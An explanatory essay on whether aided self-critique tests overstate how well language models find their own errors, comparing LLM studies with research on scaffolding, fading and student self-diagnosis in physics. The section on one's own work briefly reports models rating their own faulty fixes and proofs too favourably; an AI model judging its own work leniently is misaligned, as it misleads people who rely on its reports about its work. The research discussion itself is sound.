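# Does scaffolded self-critique overstate how well a language model finds its own errors unaided?

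## What does it mean to find one's own errors with and without help?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a large body of existing text. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, write software and check documents, and the models make mistakes at all three. In self-critique, a model reviews its own output for errors. In self-correction, it then revises its answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, describes self-correction as resting on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

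Many experiments on self-critique give the model some help: the correct answer, a list of marking criteria, or a statement that its answer is wrong. In education, a scaffold is temporary help that lets a learner do a task they could not do as well, or at all, on their own. Cognitive apprenticeship, a theory of teaching, holds that the teacher should withdraw the scaffold gradually as the learner takes over, which its proponents call fading. A model's ability to find its own errors can likewise be measured with the help, giving an aided score, or without it, giving an unaided score. Someone who gives a model a new problem has no answer key to offer, so the unaided score is the one that matters to them.

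### Answer, review, revise

The basic procedure for self-critique is a loop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer the original question again with the feedback attached. The cycle can repeat. In Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model writes a proof together with an evaluation of it, receives both back, and tries again until it gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts (at most eight in one experiment). *Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematical agents as increasingly organised around this cycle of proof, critique and revision, though some of them use a separate verifier for the critique, which is no longer self-critique.

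In intrinsic self-correction, the model decides when to stop revising its answer, with no outside information about whether or where it erred. In other experiments, the researcher compares each answer with the answer key and stops the revisions as soon as the answer is right. This signal, called an oracle label, prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the score can only stay level or rise. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because real users have no answer key.

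"Finding one's errors" also covers several different tasks. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates them:

- Detection: saying whether a solution contains an error.
- Localisation: naming the step at which the first error occurs.
- Correction: producing a solution that reaches the right answer.

A model's rate of detecting its own errors can differ widely from its rate of correcting them. Li gave three models school arithmetic problems and then returned their wrong solutions to them. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Li used separate prompts for the two tasks, and suggests that a model asked to check and correct its solution may solve the problem afresh and sometimes get the right answer, which would explain how it can correct more errors than it detects.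 Both models are old and small by now, but a better answer after revision still does not prove that a model found its error.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested correction separately by locating the errors for the model. They took solutions by Google's PaLM 2 in which the first wrong step had been marked, and had PaLM 2 regenerate each solution from that step. In puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step corrected 20.4%. Knowing the location therefore helped considerably, but restarting from a random step achieved nearly half the same repair rate.

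Locating an error is usually harder than detecting that one exists. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to check solutions to olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 89.7% at judging whole solutions and 70.6% at identifying the first faulty step, on a measure that gives sound and faulty solutions equal weight.

### The kinds of help, and what each gives away

Suppose pens cost £2 for a pack of three, and a model is asked what twelve pens cost. It writes in step 1 that twelve pens make four packs, and in step 2 that four packs at £2 cost £6. An experimenter who wants the model to find the error could offer any of the following, listed roughly from least to most revealing.

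| Help | What the experimenter might supply | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt | "Check your work." | Nothing about this solution |
| General criteria | "Full marks only if every step is correct." | What counts as an error in any solution |
| Marking scheme | "One point for the number of packs, one for multiplying by the price." | The parts a good solution to this problem needs |
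| Oracle label | "Your answer is wrong." | That an error exists |
| Error's location | "The first mistake is in step 2." | That an error exists, and where |
| Reference answer | "The correct answer is £8." | Whether the final answer is wrong, and what it should be |
| Reference solution | "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × £2 = £8." | All of that, plus a correct route to compare step by step |

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a solution. It can be general, or it can be a marking scheme written for one problem. Shao and colleagues used general criteria: a proof earns 1 if it is completely correct and clear, 0.5 if it is broadly right with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors or severe gaps. These criteria apply to any proof, so they give no information about a particular one. A detailed enough marking scheme, however, may come close to a reference solution.

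The wording of a general prompt can also affect the model's answer. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues told the model to assume its answer could be correct or incorrect, and then to "report any serious problems you find". They suspect that an extra instruction like this can itself push a model away from a good first answer.

A model given an oracle label does not have to detect whether an answer is wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) contains a prompt which states that the final answer is incorrect, so at least one step must contain an error, and instructs the model to name the step where the solution started to go wrong. A correct reply is evidence only that the model can locate an error once told that there is one. Correcting the error can still be difficult. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026),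 GPT-4o-mini received wrong solutions with no hint except that they were wrong, and repaired 16.9% of them in up to three attempts.

With a reference answer, a model can check a solution by comparing final answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that does only this, flagging a solution whenever its final answer differs from the key and ignoring the reasoning. Of 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions, 107 contained an error. The rule caught 83 of these and raised no false alarms. The 24 it missed had the right answer but flawed reasoning, which the reference answer can't reveal. It may even mislead, since a matching answer can make the reader check the reasoning less carefully.

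How the experimenter presents the answer also matters. Yeadon and colleagues tested every model on several versions of the task. One presented the answer as an unverified candidate, another as certainly correct, and a third revealed it only after the model had committed to a verdict.

At the most heavily assisted extreme, a checking prompt printed in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) includes both the reference solution and the reference answer, then asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the earliest wrong step in a student's work. This is a sensible way to grade students, but it would be a poor way to learn which errors the model can find unaided.

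The order in the table can change with the task and the solution. On a yes-or-no question, an oracle label of "wrong" reveals the reference answer. A task to prove a stated theorem has no separate final answer to reveal, and a marking scheme may give away most of the proof. When a solution has the right answer but a bad argument, the error's location reveals far more than the reference answer does.

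Help that reveals more is not always more useful, either. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to name the first wrong step in school pupils' word problems, with and without a reference solution. Five models did better with the solution, but the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, dropped from 45.0% to 30.4%.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

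The detection rate is the share of faulty solutions that a reviewer flags. It is nearly useless without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct solutions that the reviewer flags, because a reviewer that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

Some real models do behave like this. Of the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested without a reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the largest share of faulty solutions (97.2%), but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions and passed only 7.8% of the sound ones. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, found a similar contrast when models checked worksheets for radiation doses and related calculations. Mistral Large 3 flagged 96% of the worksheets with a planted error and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 99%, but Mistral Large 3 also flagged 67% of the correct worksheets, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

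Two measures combine the detection rate, D, and the false-alarm rate, F. Nusrat reports D − F, which is 0 for a reviewer that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large 3 scores 0.29 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.97. Other researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of D and 1 − F, which is 0.5 for a reviewer that flags at random. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + D − F)/2, so either measure can be calculated from the other.

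Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers fail in the opposite direction, accepting nearly every step they read. GPT-4.1's step-by-step scores in their test imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the faulty ones.

The way an experimenter prompts a model can also shift it between these failures. Tyen and colleagues found that models wrongly flagged more error-free solutions when the prompts went through the work one step at a time. They suggest this happens because each extra question gives the model another chance to say "wrong". If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently at each step, it will object somewhere in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

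Li's detection rates, which range from 10% to 82%, are hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, which gives no false-alarm rate. The model that scored 82% may be good at judging its own work, or it may just tend to call solutions wrong, whether or not they are.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when errors are rare. Half of Nusrat's test cases contained an error. Nusrat calculates that if only 1% did, at most 9% of the alarms raised by seven of the twelve models when checking a bare result would be for real errors.

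### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. It then reviews all 100 answers twice, once with the reference answers and once without them.

| | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 40 wrong answers | 36 | 14 |
| Flags among the 60 correct answers | 2 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 36/40 = 90% | 14/40 = 35% |
| False-alarm rate | 2/60 = 3.3% | 6/60 = 10% |
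| Detection minus false alarms | 86.7 points | 25 points |

Without help, the detection rate falls from 90% to 35%. The false-alarm rate also rises, so the model is worse at telling right from wrong, not merely more cautious about raising alarms. Overall accuracy would hide much of this decline. The unaided model still gives the right verdict on 68 of the 100 answers (14 errors caught and 54 correct answers passed), but a reviewer who flags nothing would be right on 60.

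The example supports the claim that the aided score is higher than the unaided score, but it doesn't show that the aided score predicts the unaided score poorly. Testing that would require comparing the two scores across more than one model.

Suppose three models have aided detection rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. If their unaided rates are 35%, 25% and 15%, the aided rate is 55 points too high for every model, but it still ranks them correctly, and subtracting 55 points gives the exact unaided rate. If their unaided rates are instead 15%, 35% and 25%, the average drop is still 55 points, but the model that did best with help does worst without it, so someone choosing a model by its aided rate would be badly misled. A researcher needs both rates for each of several models to distinguish these cases.

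### One's own work and another's

Much of the evidence on error-finding comes from models that check somebody else's work. Nusrat's worksheets were attributed to a fictional colleague, and the solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' study came from three models that were mostly not the checkers. In Tyen and colleagues' test, PaLM 2 checked solutions it had written itself, and they warn that this may bias its results.

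One reason to expect self-critique to be harder is that the false belief behind a mistake is still there at review. In one type of radiation-dose calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a necessary correction for distance in 19 of 20 attempts, and in five of them it stated that no such correction was needed. In the one test case that planted the same omission in a colleague's result, the model accepted the result. A model can also miss the omission when it uses the right method in its own work. In a follow-up test, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but still accepted 6 of 20 results that lacked it.

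The other reason is that models tend to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software fixes and rate their correctness from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with whether each fix passed its tests. When fixes were presented in a new conversation as a user's submission, a working fix outscored a failing one 99% of the time. The figure was 89% when the model rated the fix in the same reply in which it wrote it, and 92% when it rated it one turn later. Merely telling the model that it was the author did not produce the effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors come from outside. Shao and colleagues found that their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.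 A test on other people's work can therefore overstate how well a model finds its own errors, even when the experimenter gives no help.

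## What does cognitive apprenticeship say about withdrawing support?

Cognitive apprenticeship grew out of research on how adults help small children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied a tutor who helped thirty children aged three to five fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, tried spoken help before touching the blocks, and chose what help to give next based on whether the child had just succeeded or failed. Wood and colleagues were the first to call such help scaffolding. The tutor handles the parts the child cannot manage so that the child can concentrate on the rest. They thought scaffolding could help a child finish the task and also become competent much faster than the child would alone.

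*The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) connects this work with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished what a child can do alone from what the same child can do with guidance, and called the distance between them the zone of proximal development. Two children who do equally well alone may do very differently with guidance, and Vygotsky considered the guided level more relevant to teaching. In this tradition, an aided score is useful in itself because it indicates what a child is ready to learn. Some later psychologists used the idea to build tests that count the hints a child needs.

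### From the tailor's shop to the classroom

*Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987), a report that became a book chapter in 1989, bases its model on craft training. It draws on the anthropologist Jean Lave's description of tailors in West Africa, whose apprentices sew garments from precut pieces before they learn to cut them, and make drawers before blouses. The master demonstrates the skill, then helps the apprentice, and once the apprentice has a grasp of it, offers only limited hints, refinements and feedback. Pea believes Collins and colleagues were the first to call this last stage fading.

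A tailor's apprentice can see a crooked seam and can usually work out which step went wrong. Collins and colleagues think that learning to correct oneself depends, early on, on being able to see mistakes this way. Mistakes in school subjects, such as misunderstanding a paragraph, are not visible like this, so the researchers recommend extra techniques for teaching students to monitor themselves. Students compare their own problem-solving with an expert's, and they take turns producing work and criticising it, since a beginner struggles to learn both at once. Eventually each student should be able to do both alone. Finding one's own errors is therefore one of the skills that cognitive apprenticeship aims to teach.

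Collins and Brown, with Ann Holum, restated the theory for schoolteachers in 1991 in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers. The article describes scaffolding and fading alongside modelling and coaching. In modelling, the teacher performs the task while thinking aloud so that students can follow the reasoning. In coaching, the teacher watches students attempt the task and offers hints, feedback and new tasks.

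Scaffolding can range from doing almost the whole task for the student to giving an occasional hint. It can also be an object, such as short skis for a beginner. A teacher who provides scaffolding has to diagnose what the student can't yet do in order to take over only that part.

One example in the AFT article comes close to self-critique. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld had college students solve problems in small groups, and asked each group what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how success would help them find a solution. The students learned to expect these questions and gradually began asking themselves the same ones. The questions contained no hints about any particular problem, so they are more like the general prompt "check your work" than an answer key.

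### Reciprocal teaching

The theory's best-known example is reciprocal teaching, a method of teaching reading designed by Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown. It was for seventh-grade students, aged about twelve or thirteen, who could read fluently but understood little of what they read. The teacher and student silently read a paragraph. Then one of them acts as the teacher and asks a question about the paragraph, summarises it, clears up anything confusing and predicts what will come next. They swap roles as they go through the text.

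At first the real teacher gives a lot of help. If the student cannot think of a question, the teacher might suggest beginning with "why". If that fails, the teacher might ask a question and have the student reword it. The teacher withdraws this help as the student improves. *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (Palincsar and Brown, 1983) describes the pilot study in detail. In the early sessions, 46% of the students' questions were unclear or were not really questions. By the end, the figure was 2%.

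The AFT article reports that the pilot raised reading comprehension scores from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later the students still scored 60%, and one more session brought them back to 85%.

The scores of 15%, 85% and 60% are all unaided. Palincsar and Brown (1984), in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities*, explain that each day the students read a new passage on their own and answered ten questions on it from memory. The rise from 15% to 85% therefore shows what they learned, and the fall to 60% shows how much of it they lost over six months. Neither change shows the immediate effect of taking help away, because the researchers did not score comprehension while the teacher was helping.

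The closest thing to a test of withdrawing support came when the daily lessons stopped but the daily tests continued. Two students who had reached about 80% stayed at that level, which is good evidence that they no longer needed a lesson just before the test.

However, the pilot had only four students, and their results were uneven. Two began with a simpler exercise, in which the teacher guided them to the answers in the text. Their scores rose from about 15% to 50% with it, and then to about 80% with reciprocal teaching. The other two received reciprocal teaching first and reached only about 50%, though they averaged 77% and 87% when the researchers brought it back for three days at the end. Palincsar and Brown conclude that the simpler exercise should come first, but two pairs of students are weak evidence for that.

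Students could also get some help during the tests by asking about words they couldn't read or understand, though none did so until reciprocal teaching began. The researchers arranged other tests in the students' ordinary social studies lessons, without mentioning any connection to the study. The four students' percentile ranks on these tests rose by 46, 34, 20 and 4 points. The student who gained 4 points had learned to do well on the study's own tests, but hardly any of that improvement carried over to the classroom.

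Larger studies followed, but their published summaries differ somewhat. For students taught in pairs, Collins and colleagues report a rise from about 20% to 60%, while the AFT article reports one from about 30% to 80%. Both report little change eight weeks later.

None of this isolates the effect of fading. In their main experiment with pairs of students, Palincsar and Brown compared reciprocal teaching with three alternatives: practice at locating answers, daily tests alone, and ordinary lessons. Reciprocal teaching produced larger and more lasting gains than practice at locating answers. But it combines demonstration, practice, feedback and fading, and no group received the first three while keeping full support throughout, so the method could work well even if fading contributed nothing.

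A programme for teaching children to write distinguishes aided from unaided results more clearly. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave schoolchildren cue cards with openings such as "An important point I haven't considered yet is…". A teacher first showed the children how to plan an essay with the cards, thinking aloud. The children then planned their own essays with the cards, which the teacher gradually took away. The researchers compared recordings of the children thinking aloud before and after the teaching. According to the AFT article, the children reflected significantly more on their plans afterwards, even without the cards.

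In separate studies, Scardamalia and Bereiter gave children prompts for evaluating, diagnosing and revising their compositions. With all the supports combined, the children revised their ideas ten times as often. This result was measured with the prompts in use, so it does not establish that children will keep revising ideas without them. The planning study does support a conclusion about unaided work, because the researchers looked at what the children did without the cards.

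### Is there a rule about when to judge competence?

The founding texts on cognitive apprenticeship offer advice on teaching. Collins and colleagues and the AFT article discuss when a teacher should help and when to stop, and they present fading as a way to make students independent. Critics of self-critique experiments could infer from this advice that competence may be judged only after the support has gone, but the texts don't state that rule.

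In cognitive apprenticeship, a teacher who scaffolds a task does the parts that the student cannot yet manage. A successful result is therefore partly the teacher's work, and the result alone doesn't show how much the teacher contributed. Fading, the gradual withdrawal of this support, is supposed to end with a student who can work alone. It is reasonable to infer that testing whether a particular student has reached that point requires seeing the student work without help.

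Researchers can infer students' independent ability before support is fully withdrawn. Palincsar and Brown gave unaided tests before, during and after the teaching, so they could track that ability while the lessons continued. An aided score still has some value during this period, but it can't replace an unaided one.

Pea comes closest to stating a rule. He argues that researchers who use software as a scaffold must prove that it takes learners beyond what they would have done alone. They should also establish what kind of fading would let each learner keep performing independently in new situations that matter. Pea wants this evidence for every learner, not just for a few who make the software look good. He also asks for independent evidence that the learner cannot do the task unaided, since otherwise the support may be unnecessary.

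These demands apply to anyone who claims that a scaffold works. Testing that claim is slightly different from judging competence, but in practice both require measuring performance with and without the support.

### Support that never fades

Pea argues that fading is an intrinsic part of scaffolding. If the support never fades, he calls the result distributed intelligence, meaning an achievement of the person, the tools and the surroundings together. He describes intelligence in this sense as "accomplished rather than possessed".

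People aren't expected to learn to do without most tools. No one expects people to learn to reach the next floor without stairs, and scientists use software to fit statistical models that they could never fit by hand. In these cases it is pointless, or even meaningless, to ask how well the person would do unaided. Pea jokes about an imagined history of personal computing in which educators insisted that users learn to do everything without the computer.

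Pea is more worried about educational software. Some of the programs he reviews require students to choose from menus that contain the categories a scientist would use. One program for studying videos of animal behaviour makes students separate their observations from their interpretations, so their finished work contains the distinction whether or not they understand it. Pea asks whether students would make the same distinction without the program, and compares the danger to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner.

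Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. In some experiments, a language model also depends on such a person, because it receives an oracle label or a reference answer. A calculator is a different kind of help, since its user doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

Pea's distinction also gives defenders of aided scores a good reply. He asks why anyone should fade a support that people can count on having, and suggests that insisting on fading may be "somewhat Puritanical". He thinks it is more sensible to weigh the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to do without it. If a company always gives its model a rubric when asking it to check a document, the company has no particular reason to care how the model does without one. The aided score measures how well the model and the rubric work together, which is what the company wants to know.

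This reply is right as far as it goes. How far it goes depends on whether the help will really be there:

| Help | Can a user supply it for a new problem? | Is the aided score the relevant one? |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria | Yes, the same criteria fit any solution of that kind | Yes, if the user always supplies them |
| Marking scheme for one problem | Only if someone has already worked out what a good solution needs | Yes for marking many answers to one question, rarely for a new question |
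| Oracle label or reference answer | Not usually, since the user is looking for the answer | Rarely |

The criteria that Shao and colleagues used for proofs belong in the first row. Automatic software tests are another support that a user may be able to keep. A programmer who always runs them can reasonably judge a model by how well it repairs code when given the test results.

Even where the reply succeeds, the aided score measures the model and its scaffold together. If a model finds 90% of its errors with a particular rubric, it would be a mistake to report the 90% without mentioning the rubric. Another user with a worse rubric, or none, may get a very different result.

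### Does fading improve learning?

The evidence for fading support is thinner than common advice to teachers suggests. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Improving early education through high-quality interactions*, a guide for teachers of young children, for example, warns that children can become dependent on others if teachers do not fade their support. Pea complained in 2004 that none of the four articles he was reviewing reported any results on fading, although one of them surveyed dozens of software systems.

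In *Supporting Students' Construction of Scientific Explanations by Fading Scaffolds in Instructional Materials*, McNeill, Lizotte and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of withdrawing support during an eight-week chemistry unit with 331 seventh-grade students. Some students received detailed written prompts for every investigation, while others received less and less detail as the unit went on. Both groups learned to write better explanations. On a test without prompts, the students whose prompts had faded gave stronger reasoning than the other group, but only on some of the chemistry topics.

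That is modest support for fading, but a much broader review found no advantage. Belland, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, combined 144 experiments on software that supports students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The software improved students' results by a respectable 0.46 standard deviations on average, and the size of the gain did not depend on whether the support changed over time.

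The review gives reason to doubt that support must fade for students to learn. Students may learn a great deal from help that stays constant until the final test. But the review does not prove that fading is useless, because the experiments it compares differed in many other ways, and a badly timed reduction in support could cancel out the benefit of a well-timed one.

Whether help has a lasting effect depends partly on the kind of help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students could use an ordinary chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints designed with teachers' input and avoided giving away answers. A third group practised without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

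Students who used the ordinary chat program scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students who used the version with hints scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both programs were teaching the students a lot.

This experiment is the clearest classroom evidence against treating an aided score as a measure of independent ability. However, the students were solving problems, not looking for mistakes in finished work. They also lost the help all at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether withdrawing it gradually would have protected them.

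### A model does not learn during a test

The analogy between students and models has a serious limit. A student who gets help with a problem may learn from it, but an ordinary test of self-critique doesn't change a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that its behaviour depends on. Help in one conversation therefore leaves the model unchanged for the next. An experimenter who removes the answer key is comparing two conditions rather than completing a course of teaching.

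Several of the classroom results therefore have no counterpart in such a test. A model with fixed weights can't forget over six months, as Palincsar and Brown's students partly did. It also can't become worse at mathematics because it relied on help during practice, which probably explains the lower exam scores in Turkey. If a model does worse without a reference answer, the drop reflects how much the answer was helping at that moment.

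Gradual withdrawal also means something different for a language model than for an apprentice. An experimenter could give a model a full solution, then only the final answer, then nothing. If each test ran in a separate conversation, the experiment would measure how performance depends on the amount of help, and the order of the tests would make no difference. Within one conversation, the model can still use earlier text, so a worked solution might help it with the next problem, but only while that text remains available.

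Aided and unaided performance are in one respect easier to compare in models than in students, because a model can review the same faulty solution with the answer in one conversation and without it in another. A student who has seen the correct solution can't forget it on request, so a researcher must use a new problem or another student for the unaided test. With a model, the experimenter can repeat both reviews many times, and the difference between the two scores can't come from one set of problems being harder.

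The help in these experiments is also only loosely a scaffold in the original sense. The tutor in the block-building study adjusted each intervention to what the child had just done. An experimenter who attaches a reference answer to every solution doesn't assess what the model needs, and some of the models may not have needed the help. Pea raises the same objection to educational software that gives every student the same prompts.

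Cognitive apprenticeship is useful for studying self-critique because it draws attention to how much of any aided score is due to the help. Its advice on how to withdraw support applies more closely to training than to evaluation, because training changes the model's weights and a developer can reduce the help as the model improves.

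## Did students who found their mistakes with help do better without it?

Physics education researchers Edit Yerushalmi, Elisheva Cohen, Andrew Mason and Chandralekha Singh used cognitive apprenticeship to design two experiments on self-diagnosis, in which students find and explain the mistakes in their own solutions. About 200 students in an introductory physics course at a US university took part, most of them studying biology or preparing for medicine. Mason's *Reflection on Problem Solving in Introductory and Advanced Physics* (2009) gives the fullest account of both experiments.

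In each experiment the students solved a problem in a quiz. In their next class, a teaching assistant gave them photocopies of their solutions and asked them to circle their mistakes and explain them, with some credit for trying. They had practised beforehand on an invented student's wrong solution, and the teaching assistant had shown them how to diagnose it. The classes then received different help with their own work:

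| Group | What happened in class | Students (first quiz) |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and rubric | The teaching assistant sketched the correct solution, and students filled in a rubric as they diagnosed their mistakes | 31 |
| Worked solution | Students compared their work with a complete written solution | 28 |
| Textbook | Students diagnosed their mistakes using their notes and textbook | 25 |
| Control | The teaching assistant explained the solution, and students did no self-diagnosis | About 100 |

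The rubric covered how well the student had described the problem, constructed a solution and checked the answer. The student also used it to label each mistake as physics, mathematics or something else. The rubric would fit almost any physics problem, so only the outline contained information specific to this one.

Each group kept the same kind of help for both quizzes, so the experiments compare different amounts of help but don't test what happens when a teacher gradually withdraws it.

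The researchers scored each self-diagnosis from 0 to 1. The physics score is roughly the share of a student's physics mistakes that the student identified, with partial credit for incomplete explanations. *Identifying Differences In Diagnostic Skills Between Physics Students* (Mason, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes one student in the outline group who scored only 0.17 for physics on the quiz but, after hearing an outline of the solution, scored a perfect 1 for diagnosing the physics mistakes. The student noticed, for instance, that a calculation used the wrong mass.

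Every student made mistakes on both quizzes, so the researchers had no correct solutions on which to measure false alarms.

### A hard problem

The first quiz was unusually difficult for this course. A 55 kg girl sits on a bathroom scale in a roller-coaster car. The car starts from rest at a height of 15 metres, then goes over a bump 5 metres high, where the track follows a circle with a radius of 30 metres. What does the scale read at the top of the bump?

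Taking the acceleration due to gravity as 10 m/s², conservation of energy gives v² = 2 × 10 × (15 − 5) = 200 m²/s², where v is the car's speed at the top. The girl is moving in a circle, so she accelerates downwards at v²/R = 200/30, or about 6.7 m/s². By Newton's second law, her weight of 550 newtons minus the upward push of the scale must equal her mass times this acceleration, which is 55 × 200/30, or about 367 newtons. The scale therefore pushes with about 183 newtons, a third of her usual weight.

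A student can miss a principle, such as by never using conservation of energy, or misapply one, such as by using Newton's second law with the wrong forces. Some students treated the 367 newtons as an additional force pulling the girl down. Adding it to her weight gives 917 newtons, which would make her heavier at the top of the bump when she should be lighter.

Students with the outline and rubric scored 0.73 for diagnosing their physics mistakes, those with the worked solution scored 0.57, and those with only their notes and textbook scored 0.24. All three differences were statistically significant after Mason adjusted for the students' quiz scores.

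The worked solution came second, which is a little surprising because it shows students more than an outline does. The rubric may explain this, because it made students account for each mistake. But the outline and the rubric were always given together, and the group that used them had a different teaching assistant from the other two groups, so the experiment can't isolate the rubric's effect.

The type of mistake mattered as well. The percentages below refer only to students who had made the mistake in question:

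| Result of self-diagnosis on the hard quiz | Outline and rubric | Worked solution | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a principle, fully diagnosed it | 55% | 35% | 40% |
| Missed a principle, did not diagnose it | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Misapplied a principle, fully diagnosed it | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Misapplied a principle, partly diagnosed it | 80% | 58% | 62% |
| Misapplied a principle, did not diagnose it | 5% | 28% | 29% |

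A student can report a missing principle by comparing two solutions and seeing an equation in one that isn't in the other, without knowing why the equation belongs there. To diagnose a misapplied principle, the student has to understand what the equation means. Students with the outline or the worked solution often found the right line of the solution but gave the wrong reason for the error. They reported a "math" mistake, saying they had got a sign wrong, when they had treated the 367 newtons as a force.

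Even the students who got the most help seldom diagnosed a misapplied principle completely. Their score of 0.73 includes a lot of partial credit, so it is not the proportion of mistakes they understood.

More help did make students much more likely to notice that they had answered the wrong question. Many had calculated a new mass for the girl instead of the force on the scale. Among students who had answered the wrong question, 64% of those with the outline and rubric fully recognised the mistake, compared with 33% of those with the worked solution and 11% of those with the textbook.

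### An easier problem

The second quiz used a more conventional problem. A friend with a mass of 60 kg jumps at 1.5 m/s onto a stationary 5 kg skateboard, and the two roll up a slope together. Students had to work out whether the friend and skateboard could reach a height of 3 metres. They needed conservation of momentum to find the speed after the jump, then conservation of energy to find the height.

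The large differences between the groups disappeared. *Self-Diagnosis, Scaffolding and Transfer in a More Conventional Introductory Physics Problem* (Yerushalmi, Mason and colleagues, 2016) reports self-diagnosis scores of 0.62 with the worked solution and 0.61 with the textbook. Two classes used the outline and rubric this time and scored 0.56 and 0.70. None of the differences was statistically significant.

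Mason gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that students can find their mistakes without much help when a problem is easy enough. The textbook contained a solved example similar to the easier problem, about a ballistic pendulum, in which a projectile sticks to a hanging block and the two swing upwards. The story is different, but the solution uses the same two principles in the same order. The textbook also had separate examples of each principle. The students' books and notes had nothing so similar to the roller-coaster problem.

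A student who found the pendulum example had something close to a reference solution. The textbook group's 0.61 may reflect students' ability to find and use a relevant example, and it doesn't show how well they could have done without the book. The students were also diagnosing their own work for the second time, so practice may have helped.

The pattern of mistakes reversed too. Few students misapplied a principle, but many missed conservation of momentum. Among students who had missed a principle, 53% of those with the worked solution failed to notice the omission during self-diagnosis, even though the solution included the missing step. The figure was 48% and 68% in the two outline classes, but only 34% in the textbook group. Each of these percentages describes about a dozen students or fewer.

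Mason suggests that students focused on one principle, or assumed that the skateboard was too light to matter. They may also have missed the omission because it barely changes the answer. The skateboarder rises about 10 centimetres if conservation of momentum is included and about 11 if it is left out. Both are far short of the planned 3 metres, so a student who left it out could still correctly conclude that the plan fails and see little reason to look for a mistake.

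### The midterm exams

Each quiz was paired with a problem on a later midterm exam, which students solved without an outline, rubric or worked solution. These exams were the researchers' closest measure of what students could do once they no longer had that support.

| Group | Hard quiz: self-diagnosis | Hard quiz: midterm | Easier quiz: self-diagnosis | Easier quiz: midterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
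| Outline and rubric | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.56 and 0.70 | 0.66 and 0.68 |
| Worked solution | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Textbook | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Control | None | 0.42 | None | 0.64 |

After the hard quiz, the students with the textbook were far worse at self-diagnosis than those with the worked solution, but they did better in the midterm.

The midterm differences are much less certain than the self-diagnosis ones. One teaching assistant taught the control and outline groups and another taught the textbook and worked-solution groups, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair. The textbook group's lead over the worked-solution group has a p-value of 0.07, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the two kinds of help were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this figure is below 5%. The outline group's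 lead over the control group has a p-value of 0.11. *Effect of Self Diagnosis on Subsequent Problem Solving Performance* (Yerushalmi, Mason and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless describes that lead as significant. Mason's thesis more fairly says that the outline group did "somewhat better".

The midterm problem was also a hard test of whether students had learned from their mistakes. They had to find the greatest tension in the rope of a tyre swing, which requires the same two principles as the roller coaster problem. But they first had to realise that the tension is greatest at the lowest point, and about 15% chose the highest. When the researchers separately asked introductory students to group problems by how similar their solutions were, the students often put the swing and roller coaster problems in different groups.

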